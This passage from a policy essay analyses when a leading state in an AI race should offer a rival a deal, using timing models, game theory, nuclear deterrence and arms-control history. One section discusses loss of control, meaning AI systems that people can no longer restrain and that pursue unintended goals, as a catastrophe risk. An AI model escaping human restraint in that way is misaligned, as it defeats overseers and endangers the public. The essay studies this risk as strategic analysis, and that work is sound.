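For the first twelve and a half years the share grows by less than 2% a year, so each year of waiting makes the deal worth less in today's terms. A leader that applied the forester's rule one year at a time would offer a deal at once. But if it waited until the end, it would get about 0.67, considerably more than 0.556.

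The rule fails because the leader's growth rate crosses the cost of delay from below. The best time to fell a tree is when its growth rate, which starts above the interest rate, has fallen to meet it. The leader's growth rate starts below the 2% cost of delay and rises to meet it halfway through year 13, which makes that the worst time to sign. If the cost of delay is constant, the leader should sign either immediately or at the very end.

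The leader does better by waiting to the end if *d*, the yearly loss from delay, is below about 2.9%, and by offering now if it is higher.

Premise 3, that the gain from waiting exceeds the loss in every year, is stronger than it needs to be to support the objection that the offer never comes. The leader in this example loses by waiting in each of the first twelve years and still does best by holding out. The case for waiting also gets stronger over time, because the explosive finish gets closer. At the start, the leader should wait if it loses less than 2.9% a year by delaying. The threshold rises to 5.1% by year 10 and 8.1% by year 15.

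Suppose delay reduces the value of a deal by 4% a year. The leader should then offer immediately. But if an election or a trade dispute holds up the offer for a little over six years, the leader will then do better to wait until the end. By that time, its share is close to 1 and the rival's is close to 0, so there is little left to negotiate.

A leader that waits is also relying on a forecast that its lead will compound. After five years its share has risen only from 0.556 to 0.571, and the figures would be almost the same if its lead were not compounding at all. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months with no clear trend, which fits both possibilities. If the lead isn't compounding, the leader's terms never improve, and any loss from delay is a reason to offer now.

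### What the example leaves out

Some of the omissions favour waiting. Without a deal, the leader can still sell its AI, use it in medicine and industry, and draw on it for its own defence, so by waiting it loses only the additional benefits that a deal would bring. The prize might also grow along with the two economies, which would make a late deal worth more. Finally, waiting lets the leader find out how dangerous AI is and whether the rival keeps its promises before it commits. In investment theory, this kind of delay has value when a decision is hard to reverse and its outcome is uncertain.

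The assumption about shares, by contrast, favours waiting, because it leaves the rival with nothing in the end. But a state with nuclear weapons may be able to hold out for more. The political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 essay collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House). If the rival could always keep more than about a fifth of the prize, the leader would do better to offer now, at a discount rate of 2%. The argument for waiting therefore requires a nearly complete victory as well as a growing lead.

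The example also assumes that today's terms depend only on today's strength, although the leader might be able to bargain now on the basis of the strength it expects to have later. Finally, the example assumes that each year of delay does the same amount of harm, which is unlikely if AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable.

### Loss of control

In the example, impatience already offsets 2 of the 2.9 percentage points that the leader gains from each year of waiting. If every year without a deal also carried a 1% chance of a catastrophe that the deal would have prevented, the yearly loss from delay would be 3%, which is more than the gain, and the leader should offer now. A yearly risk of 1% amounts to about an 18% chance of catastrophe over twenty years.

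Writers on AI strategy discuss loss of control more than any other catastrophe. It occurs when people can no longer restrain an AI system that acts in ways they didn't intend. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make it part of their case against racing to build superintelligence. They take no position on how likely it is. They assume, as supporters of the race do, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. An AI system that could defeat the great powers' armed forces would threaten the survival of the state that built it if that state lost control.

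Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumption makes loss of control more likely. To overpower every other military and every other advanced AI, a system would probably have to improve extremely fast. Methods that controlled earlier systems might then fail on much stronger ones, and researchers would have very little time to develop new methods. A race makes this worse by drawing resources away from research on control. Katzke and Futerman do consider a leader that pulls away gradually, but they think it is less likely to gain a decisive advantage, because its technology would spread and other states would have time to interfere.

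In the timing example, a leader that waits gets three quarters of the improvement in its share in the last five years, when growth is fastest. If Katzke and Futerman are right, those are also the years when people are most likely to lose control of AI, so waiting for the larger share would be risky.

The economist Li Gan (*Agreements Have a Clock*, 2026) uses a scenario in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In this scenario, racing at full speed through that period carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and three quarters of the cumulative danger falls in the last three months. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes how the danger is spread over time, so the figures are not evidence of how large the danger really is.

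If the danger does come late, the best date to sign in the timing example can fall in the middle. Suppose the final year alone carries a 20% chance of catastrophe. Waiting to the end is then worth about 0.54, slightly less than offering now, while signing in year 19 is worth 0.59. The plan's advocates might welcome this, since a leader that follows it wins nearly everything and stops just in time. But the leader would have to recognise the last safe year when it came, and stop while its share was growing by 12% a year.

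The only danger that counts against delaying a deal is the danger the deal would remove. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of any superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If Washington thinks a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control of its own, it will build one and accept the 10% risk. But if a deal with good enough verification cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5%, holding back would be safer.

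Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do so. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. The threshold is that low because they value winning alone at only 2. A leader that was sure it could control its AI might value winning alone at more than 10, and it would then race even against a rival that held back. Katzke and Futerman disagree with the plan's advocates largely about how much winning alone is worth.

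A leader with time to spare could also reduce the danger without a deal by slowing down, as Aschenbrenner proposes. Gan's model suggests that this can backfire. In simulations where the follower keeps racing, two domestic safety rules lowered the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raised the overall chance of one. The rules slowed the leader late in the process, which let the follower catch up while AI was at its most dangerous.

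### When restraint becomes rational

Two RAND studies on artificial general intelligence (AGI) use game theory to work out when rivals would choose restraint. One defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks.

The simpler study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two equal countries that choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to safety. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff of *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents a shared catastrophe such as loss of control, the misuse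 of AI to make weapons or a war between great powers.

A country that accelerates alone therefore improves its expected prize by

(0.5 − x)(A − B)

and pays *c*. If the improvement is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If *c* is larger, they are in a coordination game, where mutual restraint is stable because neither gains by breaking it, but mutual acceleration is stable too.

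As an invented example, let A be 100, B be 20 and *x* be 0.3. Accelerating alone then raises a country's expected prize by 16. If *c* is 10, both countries accelerate and each expects 50, instead of the 60 each would expect under mutual restraint. If *c* is 25, mutual restraint can last, because a country expects 60 by keeping to it and only 51 by breaking it. But if one country has already accelerated, the other expects 35 by accelerating too and only 19 by holding back.

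The leaders of some AI companies describe their situation as a coordination game. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and he said he thought so. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh, who report the exchange, show that two firms that would both rather stop may still race until disaster strikes if they are slow to detect that the other has stopped, or doubt that it ever will.

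Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Let *p* be the probability that it doesn't arrive in a given round, C the return each country earns in the meantime when both keep to the baseline pace, and F the return to a country that accelerates alone. If each country sticks to one pace until AGI arrives, restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

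With a *c* of 10, the second bracket equals 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, C has to exceed F by only about 0.7 for restraint to last. If the chance is 50%, C has to exceed F by 6. So if the prize outweighs the danger, restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, which is a disadvantage for a leader that delays its offer until AGI is near. If the danger is greater, the bracket is negative and restraint gets easier as AGI approaches.

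The two countries in this model are equal, so it doesn't directly show when a leader should make an offer. Suppose instead that one country leads, with an 80% chance of being first at the baseline pace and a 90% chance if it accelerates. Accelerating is then worth only 8 to it, not 16, so a smaller danger is enough to make it hold back. But a leader that can slow down at so little risk of losing also needs a deal less. The study's other important assumption is that both governments judge the benefits and dangers alike, which Abraham and colleagues list among its limitations.

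The second RAND study, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), is less hopeful about repeated play. In its model, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but in a single round each does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds repeated rounds, the option of striking first, and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible. Each addition makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation to prevent the spread of dangerous AI becomes possible only when Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. These risks grow the longer the leader waits.

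The economist David Tan argues that even a very large shared danger does not deter states once a race has begun (Tan, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, 2026). Each side assumes that the other will carry on, and a catastrophe would hurt both whoever caused it, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect how a state compares deploying AGI now with waiting. The same is true in the RAND example, where a country facing an accelerating rival loses the 25 whatever it does. Tan also finds that a worse catastrophe widens what he calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which states deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it.

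These results depend on the strong assumptions that the loser of the race gets almost nothing and that holding back does not reduce the risk. A deal could change both. It would bind the rival as well as the leader, so holding back could reduce the risk, and Tan finds that promising the loser a large enough share of the prize would eliminate the suicide region. Aschenbrenner's offer to share the benefits of superintelligence resembles such a promise. But the promise helps by weakening the rival's reason to race, and if the leader makes it only after winning, the two states have already run the dangerous part of the race.

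### Other costs of waiting

The leader could lose its lead while it waits. According to RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), an early lead in AGI can turn into lasting economic dominance or bring only temporary gains. Katzke and Futerman point out that a rival could steal a finished model and close much of the gap at little cost. The further ahead the leader is, the more it would lose from such a theft. In the timing example, a leader that fell back to an equal share in the first year would lose a tenth of what a deal was worth to it, while one that fell back in year 19 would lose more than 40%.

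Even a leader that keeps its lead may find a deal harder to police. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines firms that have agreed to develop AI below full speed. If two firms agree on half speed and one runs at full speed for a year before the other finds out, the firm that broke the deal gains a lasting lead of six months.

Gan shows how growing computing power shortens the time each side has to respond to cheating. In Gan's scenario, both countries freeze their AI at its current level while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the frozen frontier. Two years later, it would need less than six months. The agreement stops being worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months, or about 32 months if that cost is halved. Gan studies a pause that has already begun,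 but computing power also grows while a leader delays an offer. A later agreement might therefore start with less time for each side to respond.

One point in the advocates' favour is that a large advantage in chips, which the United States has today, makes an agreement easier to enforce. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The advantage has to last to help with enforcement, so waiting does not make a deal easier to enforce if the rival is building data centres just as quickly.

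Waiting may also become dangerous at home. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled an American superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans that the United States had over other countries, which would make a coup much easier. A race adds to this danger because it leads the government to develop the technology quickly, in secret and with little public oversight. Abraham and colleagues suggest that hurried development might also cause minor accidents and a public backlash that stalls progress, in which case the leader would lose some of the advantage it was waiting for.

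Allies could also shorten the wait. The American lead in chips relies partly on foreign suppliers such as ASML, and allied governments may not keep up costly export controls indefinitely for a deal that Washington keeps postponing. If they want an agreement sooner than Washington does, they can loosen the controls, and Washington will get worse terms.

By waiting, the leader also loses the benefits a deal would already have brought. In Root's model, mutual cooperation produces the fastest economic growth, and Katzke and Futerman expect a race to divert resources from medical research and other civilian uses of AI. But the leader may give this loss little weight. If its companies earn more from AI each year, it can wait comfortably even though both countries would be richer with a deal.

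### Why a leader may underrate these costs

A government usually counts only its own losses. In Tan's two-player model, the combined loss from a catastrophe is twice the loss to either side, so even a state that fully counts its own loss will deploy AGI earlier than is best for the two together. The same bias would affect the timing of a deal, because a leader deciding how long to wait has no reason of its own to count the danger that delay imposes on the rival or on countries outside the race.

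Small risks are also easy to neglect when a government reviews its policy month by month. Gan calculates that a 1% monthly chance of catastrophe comes to about 11% over a year. Waiting one month seems to add little risk, and if nothing goes wrong, waiting another may seem even safer, although an uneventful month is weak evidence that the danger is small. By contrast, officials can see the lead grow in every new ranking of AI models.

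Ranking the two sides doesn't show whether the leader is any safer. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that an arms race can leave a state stronger relative to its rival but worse off than before. A government that judges its policy by the size of its lead could miss this.

The belief that a lead will be decisive may make leaders less careful. RAND ran exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report that participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. That response would have required bypassing the usual government procedures, in which officials from other departments would normally point out the drawbacks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing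 Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, regard an all-out race driven by this belief as a serious danger to the United States in its own right. They recommend that Washington prioritize avoiding disaster on the way to AGI over winning the race.

A leader also loses by waiting if it wrongly expects its lead to compound. Suppose the leader in the timing example expects its share to approach 1 and waits twenty years to make an offer, but its share stays at 0.556. Discounted at 2% a year, the deal it then signs is worth 0.37 in today's terms, a third less than if it had made the offer at the start.

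## What counts as decisively ahead, and whether a leader there still wants a deal

Premise 4 is that nothing fixes the date of the offer. Aschenbrenner could reply that the United States will make the offer once it is clearly going to win. That reply works only if people can tell when that moment has come and the leader still has a reason to make the offer by then.

### How far ahead is far enough

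Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage is the strictest standard, and even a state far stronger than its opponents can fall short of it. Mateusz, in a LessWrong post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was much the stronger side but did not get the political outcome it wanted. A leader would also find it hard to know that it had such an advantage. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asked in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon, a claim no one could test without starting a war.

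*Situational Awareness* calls for a healthy lead of, "say 2 years", as a safety margin. The offer of a deal depends on a separate judgement, that the United States "will decisively win". Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead of months could be decisive during a rapid intelligence explosion. If AI doubles in capability every year, a two-year lead makes the leader's systems four times as capable as the rival's. If it doubles every month, a seven-month lead makes them 128 times as capable. A leader waiting for a two-year lead could therefore gain a decisive advantage without ever being two years ahead.

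Anthropic doesn't link its figure of a 12-to-24-month lead to any offer of a deal. It expects the competition to have no end point, so even in its favourable scenario, where the lead keeps growing, Washington never offers terms. Anthropic also counts four fronts in the competition: the quality of a country's models, their use at home, their sale abroad and the country's political stability during the economic upheaval. A country could be two years ahead in model quality and behind in domestic use, so even an agreed number of months wouldn't settle who was winning.

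| Threshold | Who would judge it | What the rival could see | What the leader must then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive strategic advantage | The leader's military and intelligence services | Little, unless the leader used it | Nothing |
| Two-year lead (Aschenbrenner) | Outside testers for public models, the leader for secret ones | The gap between public models | Nothing |
| Clear path to a decisive win (Aschenbrenner) | The leader's government | Whatever its spies and analysts could infer | Make the offer, but only because it said it would |
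| 12 to 24 months (Anthropic) | Outside testers for public models, the leader for secret ones | The gap between public models | Nothing |

The two governments might also disagree about the balance of power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong, so different parties will probably reach different conclusions. Some military uses of AI would be easier to spot than others. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed alongside Lalwani, said that a rival would notice if the United States filled the ocean with sensors or built huge missile defences. It might not notice if American analysts used AI to get much more out of intelligence they already collected.

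Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, argues that there is no discrete threshold for superintelligence and that the size of the gap is what matters. If so, a leader can nearly always say in good faith that it isn't far enough ahead yet, and the rival can't prove otherwise. A test that both sides had agreed on in advance might work better, which is the idea behind capability triggers. None of the thresholds above includes such a test, so premise 4 holds for the plan as its advocates describe it.

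### The dilemma on either side of the threshold

Suppose the leader could somehow tell when it was decisively ahead. Until then, it would expect its growing lead to bring better terms next year. Once decisively ahead, it could get most of what it wants alone, and the rival would have little left to trade.

As a leader pulls further ahead, it can get better terms from a deal but have less reason to sign one. Suppose a deal is worth 100 to the two sides combined. Today the leader would get 40 without a deal and the rival 20, which leaves a surplus of 40. If they split the surplus equally, the leader ends up with 60 and the rival with 40. Some years later, the leader would get 90 without a deal and the rival 2. The surplus is now only 8, and an equal split gives the leader 94 and the rival 6. The leader's terms have improved from 60 to 94, but its gain from signing has fallen from 20 to 4. If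 the deal also required the leader to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres, or to fight for ratification at home, it might well decide not to sign.

Pimpale (2026) similarly argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a country with a large AI lead has no incentive to join an arms control treaty that would benefit only the country behind.

The surplus shrinks in the example because the leader can get 90 on its own, which assumes that it can impose its will without losing much. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, with which a state would almost certainly achieve its aims, from an "overwhelming" one, with which it would achieve them with negligible losses. Suppose that the leader would lose a further 30 by acting alone, so that it would get only 60 without a deal. The surplus is then 38, and the leader gains 19 by signing, almost as much as at the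 start. So the second half of the dilemma holds only if the leader would lose little by acting without the rival's consent.

### What a dominant leader might still want from its rival

Aschenbrenner wants the leader to make the offer because he fears last-ditch sabotage. He expects a limited period before one side pulls away irreversibly, during which the others will have a strong incentive to disable the leader's computing clusters. Once the leader can protect its clusters, this reason for a deal disappears. The offer would therefore have to come after victory had become clear but before the leader was safe from attack. In a fast intelligence explosion, that period could be only months long, and a leader that waited for slightly better terms could easily miss it.

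Delaney is fairly hopeful that the United States would prefer a settlement at that stage. He gives about a 60% chance that it would back down if China attacked its AI projects. His reasons are that the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance, and that an outcome in which both countries survive as major powers could satisfy most American aims. He acknowledges that hawks might see any such settlement as submission.

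Enforcing terms without the rival's consent could also be expensive. A confrontation with China would divert resources from a booming economy and sacrifice gains from trade, as Delaney notes. Inspectors would find hidden data centres much more easily if the Chinese government helped them than if it resisted. The American failures in Vietnam and Afghanistan suggest that such burdens can make even a far stronger state give up. But AI might reduce them. If robotic forces could replace a dictator's soldiers and police, as Aschenbrenner fears, they would also make it easier to control a foreign country.

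A leader might also want help against the spread of dangerous AI. Anthropic notes that Chinese laboratories often publish the weights of models with dangerous uses, after which anyone can remove the safeguards. A country could be two years ahead and still be vulnerable to terrorists using such a model to make a biological weapon. Beijing can stop Chinese developers from publishing far more easily than Washington can, so China would have something to trade even if it were far behind. The Cold War precedents are the test-ban treaty of 1963, the non-proliferation treaty of 1968 and the first limits on strategic arms in 1972. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) cites Hedley Bull's view that these agreements served an interest the superpowers shared in preserving "the existing distribution of power". However, the United States could use China's help on this today, so it is no reason to wait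 until after winning.

Finally, moral and domestic restraint might keep a dominant leader from using all its power. The United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did, and it didn't attack. Winter-Levy says that American leaders thought the public wouldn't tolerate a preemptive strike, and that they didn't want to start another war or look like the aggressor. But a leader that is unwilling to attack can keep its lead and leave the rival alone without offering it anything.

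Even if the leading state offers a deal, its rival may refuse. According to War on the Rocks, Soviet leaders rejected early American arms control proposals because they wouldn't sign an agreement that enshrined an American advantage in nuclear weapons. That also counts against premise 2, since the Soviet Union was the weaker side and its weakness did not make it concede more.

These are all real reasons for a dominant state to want cooperation. But most of them apply equally before it becomes dominant, and the fear of sabotage is stronger then. The leader can't use any of them to decide when to stop waiting.

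### Nuclear deterrence as a limit on dominance

The most important limit on what a leader could do alone may be its rival's nuclear arsenal rather than its rival's AI. Nuclear deterrence depends on a *second-strike capability*, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang distinguish two kinds of military dominance that AI might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in many conflicts but would leave nuclear deterrence intact. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also overcome deterrence and decide its rivals' fate. Only a strategic monopoly would amount to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

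In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the winner of the AI race won't rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives. The winner could expect to win proxy wars and might start more of them, but it couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed state. If deterrence fails, the winner could dictate terms to everyone else.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the rival's nuclear deterrent will probably survive. An attacker could try to destroy every enemy weapon at once, disable the networks that carry the launch order, or build missile defences strong enough to stop whatever was left. Submarines make it very hard to destroy every weapon at once. Seawater blocks radar, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker would have to find all the submarines and all the mobile launchers on land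 at the same moment. The defender can use decoys and jamming without having the best AI. A country that keeps its deterrent can also resist enormous economic pressure. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output but have had little success in coercing it on the issues it cares about most.

Tan gives a formula that shows how confident an attacker would need to be. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

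V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's whole arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I is the cost of the attempt. Suppose that retaliation would do damage of 1,000 and that the attempt itself costs nothing. With a 90% chance of success, the prize must be worth more than 111. With a 99% chance, it need only be worth about 10. If missile defences cut the damage from retaliation to 100, a 90% chance is enough for a prize of about 11. So AI could weaken deterrence a good deal without making a first strike certain to succeed. Tan's own model of the AI race goes further and assumes that the loser has no credible second strike at all.

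Pimpale argues that deterrence has lasted because defeating it was too expensive, not because it was physically impossible, so a leader might overcome it if AI lowers the cost. If stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, the defence will lose a spending contest. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defence will win. Radar satellites might also detect submarines by their wakes, and underwater drones could then follow the submarines. Pimpale expects more accurate missiles to allow smaller warheads, which could cut deaths in a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the taboo against one. He thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s.

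His example depends on the rival's costs staying the same. A rival only seven months behind would soon make cheaper missiles and decoys of its own, so the leader would need a much larger effective lead than it has today.

Winter-Levy points out that the outcome depends largely on whether the leader gains its military advantage faster than the rival can adapt. Nuclear forces change slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first American Columbia-class submarine, which shipbuilders began in 2020 and expect to finish in 2031. At today's pace, the leader would also need years to build satellites and interceptors, and its government would probably take time to trust them. Deterrence therefore seems likely to outlast a lead of one or two years unless AI makes research and construction dramatically faster. While deterrence holds, the leader can't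 simply dictate terms to China and still has much to gain from an agreement.

### A bargain or an imposed settlement

The value to China of Aschenbrenner's guarantee of non-interference also depends on whether deterrence still works. If China can still retaliate with nuclear weapons, it already has much of that protection. If it can't, the guarantee would be extremely valuable, but China would have no way to make the United States keep it.

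Each side in a bargain has some say over the terms because it can refuse and live with the consequences. Aschenbrenner expects China's leaders to know that "their only option is to come to the table", so he is describing something closer to a settlement that the winner imposes, even if the terms are generous. China might still prefer generous terms to none, but the United States would decide what to offer, and a later American government could withdraw it.

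The two states can strike a real bargain only if the leader still needs something that it can't easily take. That is most likely while it is ahead but not overwhelmingly so, which is also when a growing lead gives it the most reason to hold out for more. In two episodes of twentieth-century arms control, leaders in roughly that position made opposite choices.

### Battleships in 1921 and multiple warheads in 1970

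After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships and battlecruisers, and the United States could best afford to continue. Yet when the Washington Naval Conference opened on 12 November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed an immediate stop and named the ships each navy should give up. In The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, the historian John H. Maurer traces the offer largely to pressure at home. President Warren Harding had wanted to complete the American building programme, but Congress voted overwhelmingly for a resolution calling for talks. Harding said privately that if the others refused, the United States would race. Britain's economy shrank by nearly 10% that year, and Japan was spending almost a third of its national budget on its navy, so both governments were glad to negotiate.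 Japan accepted 60% of American strength in capital ships, instead of the 70% its planners wanted, in return for limits on American and British bases in the western Pacific. According to EBSCO, the 5:5:3 ratio Hughes proposed for the three navies roughly matched their existing strength. The arrangement broke down in the 1930s.

The conference is evidence that a state able to outbuild its rivals will sometimes offer terms first, and that a legislature can force it to do so. But the United States gave up a lead it might never have paid to build. Hughes believed that Congress would refuse to fund the Pacific bases. Battleships drained the budget, whereas AI earns money for the companies that build it, so a president today would face less pressure to stop because of cost. Battleships also differed from AI in that foreign governments could count them, and having more of them didn't help a country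 design the next one.

The United States made the opposite choice about MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads and send each to a different target. It began testing them in August 1968, well before the Soviet Union had any. The following year Gerard Smith, the head of the American arms control agency, proposed that both countries "stop where we are". *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) shows from American records that President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted to keep the lead. In April 1970 they proposed a ban to satisfy Congress, but required on-site inspections so that Moscow would refuse it. They also misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union could develop its own MIRVs, which it began to deploy in 1974. That December Kissinger told reporters he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about the implications of "a MIRVed world"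 (Arms Control Wonk, *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of*, 2009).

The United States did not clearly lose by waiting, even though the Soviet Union narrowed the gap. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) points out that Soviet MIRVs lacked the accuracy to destroy American missiles in their silos, and that the overall balance still favoured the United States in the early 1980s. The START I treaty of 1991 then cut the heavy Soviet missiles that worried Washington most, while leaving American high-technology weapons relatively free of limits. A defender of waiting could say that the United States got the better deal by holding out, but that deal came after two more decades of a dangerous arms race, and from a Soviet Union that was about to collapse.

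By waiting, the United States also lost the version of the deal that would have been easiest to check. In 1969 officials expected they could monitor a ban on MIRV tests with satellites and radar. Once the Americans had finished their tests in the summer of 1970, a test ban would have kept the Soviet Union behind, and Moscow no longer wanted one. Checking how many warheads each missile carried would have required on-site inspectors. Limits on AI could face the same problem if a new model is easier to detect while a laboratory is training it than after copies exist.

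Kieninger cautions that no one knows whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's proposal, since Nixon never let him make it. The case is also a poor guide to a lead that compounds. MIRVs did not speed up American weapons research, so the Soviet Union could copy them without the American lead growing faster each year.

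## Whether tomorrow's strength can be traded today

Bargaining theory gives a reason to doubt the assumption behind the objection from postponement, that the leader must become stronger before it can get better terms. If both sides can see that the lead will grow, the leader can ask today for terms that reflect its future strength. The rival has some reason to agree, because its position will get worse if it refuses.

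In the earlier timing example, the leader waited twenty years to get nearly the whole prize, and the rival got almost nothing. At a 2% discount rate, the leader's share was worth only 0.67, because the delay wiped out about a third of the prize's value. If the leader had asked for 75% at the start, it would have had 0.75 and the rival 0.25, so both would have done better. A growing lead explains why the leader would ask for more, but it doesn't by itself explain why the leader would wait to ask.

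### Forethought's model of an early deal

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) develops this argument for the United States and China. In its model, if they make no deal, one of them eventually wins a decisive strategic advantage and controls 10,000 units of resources, while the other is left with 1. The leader wins with probability *p*, and both sides agree on *p*. Both also value resources logarithmically, so going from 100 units to 1,000 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

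A state with these values dislikes gambling everything on a race. At even odds, racing is worth no more to it than a guaranteed 100 units, because 100 is two tenfold steps above 1 and two below 10,000. In general, the race is worth a guaranteed 10^(4*p*) units to the leader and 10^(4(1 − *p*)) to the rival. The surplus from a deal is whatever remains of the 10,000 units once each side has received that amount:

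10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1 − *p*))

The last two columns of this table show what each side would end up with if they split the surplus equally.

| Leader's chance of winning | Race's worth to leader | Race's worth to rival | Surplus | Leader's total | Rival's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.8 | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 | 5,789 | 4,211 |
| 0.9 | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 | 6,989 | 3,011 |
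| 0.95 | 6,310 | 2 | 3,688 | 8,154 | 1,846 |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1 | 879 | 9,560 | 440 |

Until one side is certain to win, some deal is better for both than racing. The leader would even accept half of all resources as long as its chance of winning was below about 92%. Above that, the share left to bargain over falls steeply, to less than a tenth of all resources at 99%.

### Why the odds already include a foreseen trend

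A lead can compound without any change in *p*. The lead describes where the two sides are now, whereas *p* is the chance that the leader will win in the end, so it already takes account of everything that both sides expect to happen on the way. A bookmaker who knows that a runner finishes strongly will set the odds accordingly before the race, and has no reason to change them when the runner speeds up on the last lap. Similarly, if Washington and Beijing both expected *p* to be 0.9 next year, they would already put it at 0.9 today. On average, next year's *p* must equal this year's:

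E[*p* next year] = *p* today

*p* changes only when something unexpected happens. It would fall if a Chinese laboratory matched the best American model sooner than expected, and rise if American customs officers unexpectedly ended chip smuggling. If the American lead grew from seven months to fourteen, as both sides had predicted, *p* would stay the same, because neither side would have learned anything about who was going to win.

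Unexpected changes in *p* reduce the surplus on average, because the surplus falls faster as *p* approaches certainty. If *p* is 0.8 today, the surplus is 8,409. If *p* is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9 in a year, the surplus will then be either 9,353 or 6,016, an average of 7,685. Forethought shows that the expected surplus falls in this way whatever the starting odds, and concludes that the two sides should make a deal as early as they can.

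### Paying the leader not to wait

Forethought acknowledges that the leader may still have a reason to hold out, but argues that the rival can pay the leader to settle early. It gives no figures for such a payment, so the figures below extend its model.

With *p* at 0.8, an equal split of the surplus gives the leader 5,789 units today. Waiting a year will give it 6,989 if *p* rises or 5,308 if *p* falls. A leader with logarithmic values considers that gamble as good as a guaranteed 6,091, so it prefers to wait, even though nobody expects its chance of winning to rise. A rise in *p* would increase the value of racing alone from 1,585 to 3,981, while a fall would reduce it only to 631.

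The rival loses by waiting. An equal split of today's surplus would give it 4,211, but next year it would get either 4,692 or 3,011, and it values that gamble the same as a guaranteed 3,759. Waiting is worth 6,091 to the leader, so the two values total 9,850, which leaves about 150 of the 10,000 units to spare. If they agree today on 6,150 for the leader and 3,850 for the rival, both do better than by waiting. The rival accepts 361 units less than under the equal split, and in return the leader settles today.

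One postponement wastes about 150 units, or 1.5% of the prize. The average surplus falls by more than that, from 8,409 to 7,685, but most of the fall is not waste because the two sides can still divide all 10,000 units next year. If they keep waiting until one of them has won, however, they lose the entire 8,409. A government could therefore consider each delay minor and still lose nearly everything a deal was worth. Because agreeing this year rather than next saves only 1.5%, a hostile legislature or a slight misjudgement could prevent a deal in any given year. The model leaves out catastrophe during the race, which would increase the loss from each delay.

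### When the two sides expect different futures

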